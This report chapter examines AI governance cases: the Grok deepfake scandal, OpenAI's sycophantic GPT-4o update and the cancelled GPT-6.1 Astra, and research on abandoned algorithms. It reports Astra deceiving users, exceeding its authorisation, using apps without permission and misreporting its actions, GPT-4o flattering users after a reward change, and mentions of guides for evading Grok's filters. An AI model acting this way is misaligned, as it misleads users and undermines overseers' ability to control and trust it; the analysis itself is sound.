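In 2021 Fanny Hidvegi, Daniel Leufer and Estelle Massé of the campaign group Access Now argued that the EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks. In their view, companies have to respect people's rights however risky a system is, and a risk-based law lets a company judge for itself how much it has to do to protect them.

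Ronald Dworkin made an older, philosophical version of this objection when he described rights as "trumps", which defeat ordinary arguments about the general good. If a million users each get a little amusement from the editing button, a scoring method can let their combined amusement outweigh one woman's humiliation, but on Dworkin's view that total should never enter the decision.

Defenders of risk assessment can reply that human rights law also involves weighing competing interests. A few rights are absolute, such as the right not to be tortured. European courts let governments limit most others, including privacy and free expression, if the limit is *proportionate*. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* acknowledges that even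 the new bans on sexual deepfakes interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but argues that the interference is proportionate because the bans are narrow.

The reply refutes the view that rights can never be weighed, but it is a much weaker defence of risk scores, because a proportionality test involves different questions. A judge asks whether some less intrusive measure would achieve the same aim, and the party limiting the right has to show that none would. A team with a risk matrix can skip that question and go straight to reducing the score. In Amsterdam, a proportionality test would have required the city to answer the Participation Council's objection and explain why simpler forms or more staff could not prevent the same errors.

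Assessors could borrow a first step from rights law and still rate risks. They would ask whether the organisation needs the system at all, and rate its risks only if it does.

### The Grok image tool

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X, which has Grok built in. In late December 2025, X added a button that let users use Grok to edit pictures on the site. Users began asking it to show women in bikinis or undressed, and Grok posted the results publicly. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among the people whose ordinary photos users altered.

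| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early January 2026 | X warns users against making illegal content with Grok |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its internal documents about Grok |
| 9 January | X limits Grok's image tool on the network to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opens an investigation into X |
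| 14 January | X announces that Grok will no longer edit photos of real people on X to show them in revealing clothing |
| 26 January | The Commission opens formal DSA proceedings |
| February | The British and Irish data protection regulators open inquiries |
| 2 December | The EU's new bans take effect |

On 7 January, *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported that Grok was still making sexualised pictures of prominent women and minors, days after X's warning.

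X never halted the tool. It first limited use to subscribers, then restricted the tool's functions, and it also promised to block pictures of real people in underwear or bikinis in countries where such pictures are illegal. The first restriction was badly aimed, because subscribers could still undress pictures of women. The second addressed the harm but left gaps. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that the magazine *Wired* had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly.

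Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the Philippines did the same a few days later. All three had restored access by early February, after X promised more safeguards.

### How many pictures

The best-known estimates come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X over 11 days, starting on 29 December. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, and 101 of the images appeared to show children in a sexualised way. Scaling up gives about 3 million sexualised images, including around 23,000 of children. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000.

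*The New York Times* used image-recognition models, checked some of the results by hand, and reached a lower estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women among 4.4 million images posted over nine days. It called this estimate conservative and did not count men or children.

Neither figure is a count of victims. The campaign group included images of people in swimwear or underwear in its count, and did not examine the original photos or the users' requests. Some of the pictures may show invented people, or users who edited photos of themselves. But both estimates cover only what Grok posted on X, not anything people made privately in the separate Grok app.

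Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This slightly overstates the evidence, although 19,000 images would be almost as alarming. The 23,000 figure is the middle of the estimate, and some of the sexualised images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

### Had X assessed the tool?

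The DSA requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the risks of their services every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The platforms must then reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit. X is large enough to have these duties.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" and described the controls as managed. The sections on protecting minors mostly concerned checking users' ages and keeping children off the site, which cannot protect a child whose picture a stranger has uploaded.

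Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between X and Grok, which comes in three versions, and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system that X's assessments should have covered. For the version that posts its answers on X, this is a convincing reply to any argument that Grok is a separate product. The annual reports may have been finished before the editing button appeared in December 2025, but the DSA requires an assessment before launch to cover such cases. When the Commission opened its case, it said it would examine whether X had carried out and submitted this assessment. Nobody has published one.

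The danger was foreseeable, because xAI had launched a "spicy" mode for videos in August 2025 and journalists quickly got it to show Taylor Swift topless. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year, or 28 to 42 million for each member of that team.

The AI Act's rights assessment would not have applied to Grok's image tool, even if it had been in force. Article 27 covers high-risk systems that public bodies, public service providers and some financial companies use, and an image tool on a social network is neither high-risk nor run by one of these organisations. The GDPR is more promising, because a photo of an identifiable woman is her personal data whether or not she has an account. The Irish regulator is examining whether X carried out the data protection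 assessment the GDPR requires.

### Where the cases stand

The Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. In the UK, Ofcom (2026) published an update on its investigation on 14 October, nine months after opening it. That investigation excludes pictures that people create in the stand-alone Grok service, which Ofcom said in February it could not investigate under the Online Safety Act, the British law on harmful online content.

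Under that law, Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported. The maximum fine under the DSA is 6% of worldwide turnover.

X says users are responsible. In January it announced that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and accused critics of wanting to suppress free speech. In July, xAI sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, this was the company's first such case, and xAI was itself being sued by plaintiffs who held the company responsible.

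X decided to offer the tool to everyone, post the results publicly and launch with weak filters. It could have prevented most of these pictures with one decision. Users who make them also deserve blame, and suing them may deter others, but lawsuits address cases one at a time, after the damage is done.

SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in the documents for its stock market listing, according to Clubic. Like any financial estimate of legal risk, this figure does not account for harm to women who never sue.

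### What the new bans cover

The Commission's original proposal for the 2026 amendments did not ban sexual deepfakes. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament both added a ban in March, two months after the scandal. In the Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, Michael McNamara, one of the members who led its work on the law, said that "nudification" apps harm "real people, overwhelmingly women".

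The bans apply to a provider if the system is meant to produce non-consensual intimate pictures or child sexual abuse material. They also apply if the system's design makes such material a foreseeable and repeatable result, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct reported misuse. Deployers break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

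The second situation fits Grok much better than the first, since xAI built a general image tool. It also puts the duty on the company, so xAI can no longer defend itself by saying that a user typed the request. If users publish a guide to bypassing the filters, the provider has to respond.

But the ban on intimate pictures has a large gap. The ban covers realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* expressly leaves out partly nude pictures that show neither. A picture altered to put a colleague in a bikini without her consent, the typical request in January, would therefore usually fall outside the ban. She could still rely on privacy law or her country's rules on the use of her image. Lawmakers had reason to draw the line there, because a broader ban could catch satire and online shops that let people try on clothes.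 But they could have dealt with the shops by requiring the consent of the person in the picture, as they did for nudity.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule when it had not enforced the old ones. The new and old rules are linked, however, because the amended law makes the DSA risk assessment the "first point of entry" for checking AI built into a very large platform. In X's case, that means starting with reports that left Grok out. The Commission's AI Office can investigate breaches of the AI Act separately, but information from a DSA investigation can be used in an AI Act case only if the company agrees.

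### How fast a legal halt can come

Indonesia blocked Grok within about three weeks of the button's launch, before the European and British investigations had begun. X restricted the tool four days after the block. The investigations and the bad publicity probably added to the pressure on X, but no European regulator had ordered it to turn the tool off by then.

Even if a regulator had given X only the 15 working days in Article 79, Grok would have produced another 5.7 million sexualised images in those three weeks, at the campaign group's estimated rate of about 270,000 a day. The AI Office, which now supervises Grok under the AI Act, has no fixed deadline. It must send a company its preliminary findings before it can decide that the company broke the law and order it to comply within a "reasonable period". Daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover should make a company comply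 quickly, but only once it has received that order.

Under the DSA, the Commission can order emergency interim measures if there is a risk of serious damage to users and the evidence points to a breach. It said in January that it might do so if X made no meaningful changes. In the UK, Ofcom has to ask a court for an order to block a service. Ofcom's head of online safety told a parliamentary committee by letter that this process does not allow "particularly speedy action" (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Even an interim order takes about as much evidence as a full one. Ofcom also cannot apply once a service has stopped breaking the rules, so a company can switch a function off when an order looks likely and switch it on again later.

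Some of this delay is reasonable, because blocking a whole network silences millions of people who did nothing wrong, and a government could misuse a power to do so overnight. These reasons are much weaker for an order that disables one image-editing feature for two weeks. Griffiths suggests that Parliament consider letting Ofcom itself require urgent interim action, with limits and safeguards.

Many of the women in the pictures had never used Grok, so they had agreed to no terms and could not protect themselves by closing an account. A woman who never learns that a picture exists cannot complain about it, but the person who made it has still wronged her. A company that relies on complaints from its customers will hear about this harm late, if at all. X could have found it before the launch by asking a few testers to try the button on photos of people who had consented to the test.

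## Two OpenAI release decisions: a GPT-4o update and GPT-6.1 Astra

In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tested an update to its GPT-4o model and released it even though some of the testers had doubts. It removed the update within days. In September 2026 it cancelled another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, a few weeks before the planned launch. Astra's faults would have annoyed paying customers, whereas users had enjoyed the fault in the GPT-4o update.

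### How the update learned to flatter

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to please users at the expense of the truth or their own interests. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the GPT-4o update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. For example, the chatbot might congratulate a man about to resign in a rage instead of suggesting that he wait until morning.

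OpenAI trains such updates partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The following invented scores show how that can happen. A user asks about a bad business plan, and the model could give either of two answers.

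| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if weighted 90:10 | Total if weighted 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Praises the plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Training favours the honest answer with the first weights and the flattering one with the second, although nobody at the company decided that flattery was good.

OpenAI had also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early view was that together they may have caused the problem. A risk register with one row for each change could easily have listed them all as low risk.

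### Why the launch went ahead

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

OpenAI also had safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model, along with some answers about suicide and health. OpenAI used its tests for deception and *hallucination* (making things up) more to track progress than to block a launch. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing it as a risk in GPT-4o and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance.

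The warning came from experienced staff who chat with each new model before launch, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few people were uneasy. It launched the update because users in the trial had reacted well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

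OpenAI should have given the users' approval much less weight. Most people enjoy some flattery, so users would have liked either a better model or a more sycophantic one.

The trial was probably also too small to detect rare harms. Suppose 10,000 people took part and seven showed signs of psychosis or mania that week, the rate OpenAI later estimated. If the update raised that number by half, to ten or eleven, nobody could have distinguished the increase from chance. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users. Among that many users, the same increase would affect another 175,000.

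It is harder to judge how much weight the testers' unease deserved, because they may find something odd about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI has not published how often that happens. But instead of launching or abandoning the update, the company could have delayed it for a week while the testers worked out what was bothering them. Few users would have minded waiting for a change to ChatGPT's personality.

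### The rollback and the promises

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night, staff changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act this quickly partly because it had an earlier version ready, but the rollback could not reverse anything people had done on the model's advice.

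OpenAI then promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if it had only indirect measurements or testers' opinions and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

Under this rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. But OpenAI did not specify how many testers have to object, how strongly, or whether anyone can insist on a delay if senior managers disagree.

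### Counting users in distress

*Rolling Stone* interviewed people about relatives and partners whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside critique, argues that the April update made an existing problem much worse, but its author did not know how often such cases occur. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) followed a newspaper article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". These stories show that the harm is possible, but not how many people it affects.

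OpenAI published its first estimates in October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

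OpenAI produced these estimates by writing detailed definitions of worrying conversations, with advice from mental health clinicians, and estimating how often real conversations fitted them. The company warned that small differences in method could change the results considerably because such conversations are rare. For example, a detector that wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 1,000 would add about 800,000 people, more than the whole estimate for psychosis and mania. The three groups overlap, so the rows can't be added together.

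These figures do not measure harm that ChatGPT caused. Many of these people were probably ill or suicidal before they opened the app, and some may have got good advice from it. Comparing similar people who used different versions would better isolate the model's own effect. OpenAI could have done this with the April update, because it knows exactly when the update began and ended. If signs of psychosis had risen that weekend and fallen again by Wednesday, that would be fairly strong evidence that the update was responsible. The company's account of the episode includes no such comparison.

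The October estimates did lead OpenAI to change its testing. The company said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models.

### Retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, some because they felt they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and users protested again. By then, several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to relatives' suicides.

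OpenAI justified the retirement partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given the size of ChatGPT's user base, that could still be several hundred thousand people. Most people who didn't care which model they used had already moved to a newer one, so those who remained probably included many of the most attached. The average distress from losing the model therefore probably rose as the number of users fell. A company that looked only at usage figures would miss this and rate the harm of a withdrawal as lowest when few users remained, even though each of them was likely to be more affected.

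The protests do not show that OpenAI should have kept the model. Grief at losing a chatbot is a real harm, but it is also a sign of the dependence the company was trying to reduce, and keeping GPT-4o available would have let more people become attached to it. OpenAI was also more likely to hear from the protesters than from the people the model may have hurt, because someone whose delusions a chatbot confirms is unlikely to complain, at least at the time.

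A register entry for GPT-4o should therefore have included the harm from withdrawing it, just as the toy bear's entry included a child's distress when the bear stops talking. This hardly mattered for the April update, which people had used for only a few days, but GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 21 months. Before retiring a model that has been in use that long, a company could estimate how many people rely on it for emotional support, ask some of them what would help, and check on them afterwards.

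Longer notice helps users who are attached to the model but prolongs the risk to everyone else. Closing the model to new users first would ease that conflict, because existing users would have time to adjust and no new users would become attached. But if a model is actively encouraging people to harm themselves, even two weeks is too long, and the company would need human support ready on the day it switches the model off.

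### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was meant to handle more complex tasks without human help in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the launch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), a Reuters story. The company confirmed the decision the same day.

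Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in some respects, such as "laziness", but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation or for how it told users about its work. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose its actions. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that it went beyond its instructions without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, says that it also used apps without permission.

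These faults are worse together. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI agent to sort her invoices, and it also pays one that she was disputing. If it reports the payment, she can call the bank that afternoon, but if it reports only the sorting, she may not find out for a month.

Jain explained the decision, but neither she nor Reuters identified who had made it. OpenAI also gave no error rates and no level that the model had to reach, so outsiders cannot tell whether it missed the standard narrowly or by a wide margin. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, supported the halt but pointed out that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

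The public might never have heard of the cancellation if the *Journal* had not reported it. Similarly, the public may not learn why a Canadian department abandoned a project if the department never publishes its assessment. Because the *Journal* reported the news first, it seems slightly less likely that OpenAI cancelled the launch for publicity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for slower AI development that same month, and a company looking for praise would probably have announced the cancellation itself.

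OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it confirmed the cancellation. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September because a research model had reached the internet, and it resumed on 1 October. Public accounts give different reasons for the pause and the cancellation, so the two may have been unrelated.

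Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, also welcomed the cancellation, but he warned against simply training a model to do better on the tests it had failed. A model trained this way may pass those tests and still fail in situations it was not trained on. OpenAI would need evidence from such situations before releasing a repaired model.

### The review stages

In November 2026, OpenAI described its checks in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises the three stages in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

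| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff train and test it in closed environments | Isolation and monitoring | Whether it behaves as intended, and how easily staff can monitor it |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for ordinary work, with access to the internet and company code | The model's own behaviour, automatic filters and monitoring | Wider safety tests, a review of alerts from internal use, and outside testing of the most capable models |
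| External deployment | The public uses it | The model's own behaviour, automatic filters and later investigations | None, but monitoring continues |

Before each move, a safety review must assess the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. GPT-6.1 Astra did not reach the public stage. It is unclear whether employees kept using it internally, where an agent that exceeds its permissions could also do damage.

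Internal use is a good way to find this kind of fault, because programmers soon notice when an agent changes files they told it to leave alone. It is much less useful for finding psychological harm. OpenAI's employees are adults with jobs who understand roughly how the model works, and many of them use it to write code. They could use a model for months without noticing that it would agree too readily with a lonely 15-year-old.

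The checks after launch have a similar bias. According to 日本時事新聞, investigators look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or copying OpenAI's models, and for misbehaviour by the models. The list does not include conversations that make someone's delusions worse, though OpenAI may look for those under other policies.

### Thresholds for catastrophe

OpenAI has a separate procedure for severe harm, which the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework tracks a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in improving AI itself. If an ability reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI cannot deploy the model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development.

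Reaching a threshold therefore means that safeguards are required, but does not in itself prevent a release. OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI released the model the same day, 3 September, with stronger protections. Less than four weeks later, the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had exceeded its authority and misreported its work.

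This is understandable, because the thresholds concern what a model *could* do, while the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed concerns what it tends to do. The two may also be connected, since a developer has more reason to insist that a model respects limits if it can break into well-protected systems.

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat deception and reliability problems, among other behaviours, as possible grounds for blocking a launch. The Astra decision is good evidence that it now does so. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would block a launch over psychological harm. Customers dislike an agent that oversteps and then conceals it, so cancelling Astra made sense for both safety and sales. With the GPT-4o update, safety and sales conflicted, and the company followed the user ratings.

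In March 2026, OpenAI reportedly shelved a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, partly because of concerns about unhealthy emotional dependence and access by minors. This decision is a closer test of whether concerns about psychological harm can stop a product that people want. But investors also saw the product as a distraction from selling to businesses, so it is impossible to know whether the concerns about harm would have been enough on their own.

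### Why everyday harm falls below the thresholds

OpenAI's first framework for severe risks, from December 2023, listed persuasion as a tracked risk. The 2025 version, released about ten days before the GPT-4o update, dropped it. To be tracked under the new version, a risk generally has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm has to be either instantaneous or irremediable. A user's growing isolation over six months would be hard to fit under that last criterion, but a suicide would clearly meet it.

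In May 2026, OpenAI also introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written mainly to meet legal duties in California and the EU. It lists harmful manipulation as a risk, so a formal document again covers psychological influence. However, Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the threshold for systemic risk is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident.

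That wording fits a single event, such as an explosion, better than harm spread across many chatbot users. If a sycophantic update led to the death of one in 10,000 of the 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning, 120 people would die, more than twice the threshold. But they would die separately, and a company could count the deaths as 120 incidents, each below the threshold.

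### Should the two have equal power to stop a release?

The number of people affected is a strong reason to delay a release. OpenAI's estimates suggest that a small change in ChatGPT's behaviour could affect more than a million vulnerable people in a week, and some of the harm would be permanent. Only the company can see most of these conversations, so nobody else is likely to notice a problem before launch. Waiting also does fairly little harm, since users can keep the version they already have.

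There are good reasons for caution, however. OpenAI removed its bad update in about a day, but a release that spreads the means to make a biological weapon cannot be recalled. Psychological harm is also harder to define. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI in 2025, they agreed only about three-quarters of the time. Among 800 million people, some will always be in crisis, so a rule against releasing any model that might worsen someone's condition would block every release. Such a rule could also keep a more harmful version in use. In the same study, clinicians found 39–52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

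These objections are good reasons to use different thresholds for the two kinds of harm, but not to give one kind less power to block a release. For catastrophic risks, an absolute limit makes sense because even one failure would be unacceptable. For psychological harm, the company could refuse to release any new version that does clearly worse than the current one.

This would be practical even though crises are rare, because the company can write test conversations instead of waiting for real ones. Suppose clinicians prepare 2,000 conversations with imaginary users who are suicidal, delusional or very dependent on the chatbot. The current version responds badly in 80 of them and the new one in 120. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. An A/B test with 10,000 ordinary users might include only seven people with signs of psychosis, and some of them would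 give bad responses a thumbs-up.

Written tests can also miss dependence, because it develops over weeks and a test conversation lasts minutes. A company could release an update to 1% of users for a month and compare their conversations with everyone else's before releasing it more widely. This would expose some people to the risk, but far fewer than a release to everyone over two days.

### Who can insist on a refusal

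OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards for severe risks. Senior management can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. It is unclear how much specialist support the group has. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded its team for assessing severe risks in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

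After the Astra cancellation, Barez argued that such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. The government stop clauses in Britain and the US would not cover these decisions, since they bind public bodies, not companies selling to the public.

Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety. In November 2026, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme looked much more restrictive than that. Even full access would let researchers see a problem but not stop a launch. It would still have been useful in April 2025, when an outsider who read the testers' comments could have asked what "off" meant before the update reached 500 million people.

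## What studies of abandoned systems found

Unlike the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, many abandoned AI projects never make the news, so a few well-documented cases cannot show why organisations usually stop. Two research teams have looked for patterns across larger sets of cases. One studied campaigns against harmful systems, and the other compared publicly reported cases with projects that practitioners described in a survey.

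### Forty campaigns against algorithms

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) define abandonment as an organisation's decision to stop designing, developing or using an algorithm because of its actual or potential harms. They began with cases they knew from earlier research, then read every report posted before 2024 in three databases of AI incidents. They also consulted experts, including an anti-surveillance group, and searched for cases outside the United States and Europe. They selected 40 cases that covered a range of fields and had enough public documents to reconstruct a timeline, and stopped adding cases when no new themes emerged.

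Of the 40 campaigns, 24 had ended in abandonment. This is not a success rate, because the collection includes only systems that somebody publicly opposed. It would leave out a lending model that a bank quietly dropped after an internal review. Johnson and colleagues also counted a product as abandoned if even one of the places using it had given it up.

They divide the campaigns into six phases, which can repeat or overlap, and some campaigns skip a phase.

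| Phase | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The public learns that a system exists or does harm | Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for over a year before a report revealed it |
| Diagnosis | Critics gather evidence | Legal aid groups, researchers and nurses in Missouri estimated how a planned home care algorithm would affect 1,200 patients |
| Dissemination | Critics reach a wider audience | The Associated Press investigated Oregon's tool for screening reports of child abuse |
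| Dialogue | The system's owner responds | An executive at a US eating disorder charity accused a critic of its chatbot of lying, then took it back |
| Decision | The owner or an authority repairs, keeps or abandons the system | Oregon decided to halt its tool two weeks after the news story |
| Death | The owner winds the system down, and people seek redress | British exam boards replaced grades set by an algorithm with teachers' assessments |

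In most cases where a system had already been in use, Johnson and colleagues found that its owner did not reconsider the decisions it had influenced. Employers did not look again at rejected CVs, for example. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The state abandoned it three years later, after a court ruled against it, and paid $460,000 to three people who had sued. Hundreds of others with similar cuts received no compensation. An organisation that writes a stop condition into its risk register could also write down what it will do about past decisions.

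### What speeds up abandonment

Johnson and colleagues compared systems that were abandoned within days with those that lasted for years, and identified seven factors that affected how long a system lasted. Consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that governments and other organisations used on people who might not know about them. Someone who gets dangerous diet advice from a chatbot can post a screenshot the same day, but someone whose care hours are cut may not know that an algorithm was involved.

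A second factor is how much else depends on the system. A charity can switch off a chatbot with little disruption, but officials who lost their care algorithms in court had to scramble for another way to assess people, such as training human assessors. Johnson and colleagues recommend that organisations plan and budget for a replacement process from the start. This would also weaken the common argument that a system can't be halted because there is nothing to go back to.

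Three more factors are whether the owner gave public notice, whether outsiders could test the system, and how visible the criticism became. The sixth is whether the owner had stated the system's purpose clearly enough for critics to attack it. Some owners, for example, wanted software because they thought their staff had "too much empathy" to raise rents or cut care.

The seventh is the law. Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems, and court cases took much longer. In Idaho, lawyers for people on Medicaid spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice to reach a settlement. Johnson and colleagues conclude that banning a particular use with a new law is quicker than challenging each system under existing law. They also want vendors to share liability, because Arkansas paid the whole settlement and the organisation that developed the algorithm paid nothing.

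The evidence on publicity needs some caution because cases had to be well documented to enter the collection, so nearly all were bound to involve some publicity. The comparison between fast and slow cases is less affected by this. Oregon, for example, made its decision two weeks after the news story, four years into a pilot. But owners rarely explained their reasons in public, and Johnson and colleagues suspect that some also acted because of shareholders or financial forecasts.

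### Why organisations say they stopped

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) used 160 sources, including research papers, journalism and industry reports, to compile a list of possible reasons for abandoning AI or never building it. They sorted the reasons into six categories, then applied the list to two samples of real cases.

Chappidi and Singh drew their first set of cases from the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the field that describes the owner's response for words such as "suspension", "scrapped" and "withdrawal", and found 143 entries. They removed 52 that did not involve an AI system, or in which the owner had only modified the system or later brought it back. The remaining 91 entries, about 4% of the database, involved abandonment. In 77 of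 these (85%), the owner abandoned the system after deployment.

The second sample came from a survey of people who commission, build or oversee AI. They were recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and workshops. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects and 5 that went ahead although the respondent thought the organisation should have abandoned them.

The table shows how many cases involved each kind of reason, and most cases involved several. The paper's text and its summary table differ on four of the incident counts, so both figures appear here.

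| Reason | 91 public incidents | 17 survey cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or resistance from users, staff or the public | 45 or 48 | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 or 38 | 1 |
| Problems in development, such as poor data or performance | 23 or 26 | 14 |
| Organisational dynamics, such as changed priorities | 3 or 10 | 9 |
| Lack of money, time, expertise or computing power | 4 | 9 |

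Ethical concerns were a factor in 89% of the public incidents but only 18% of the survey cases. In all three of those survey cases, the organisation abandoned the project. None of the five respondents whose organisations continued their projects had listed an ethical concern. One of them had warned a client that software for reading leases might make things up, but the client wanted a solution that used AI.

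### How two samples give opposite answers

Most of this contrast could come from how cases enter each sample. The repository exists to record harm and controversy, so a system that nobody objected to is unlikely to appear in it. Suppose organisations abandon 1,000 AI projects, 200 of them partly for ethical reasons. If the repository includes one in five of those 200 but only one in 160 of the other 800, it gains 40 entries from the first group and 5 from the second. Ethical concerns would then figure in 40 of the 45 entries, or 89%, but in only 20% of the abandoned projects.

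The two samples also contain different kinds of systems. Many of the public cases involved discrimination or surveillance. The survey cases include a tool to summarise notifications for software engineers and an attempt to build a language model in-house, and such projects put far fewer people outside the organisation at risk. Engineers who drop a notification tool without mentioning ethics have not necessarily ignored an ethical problem.

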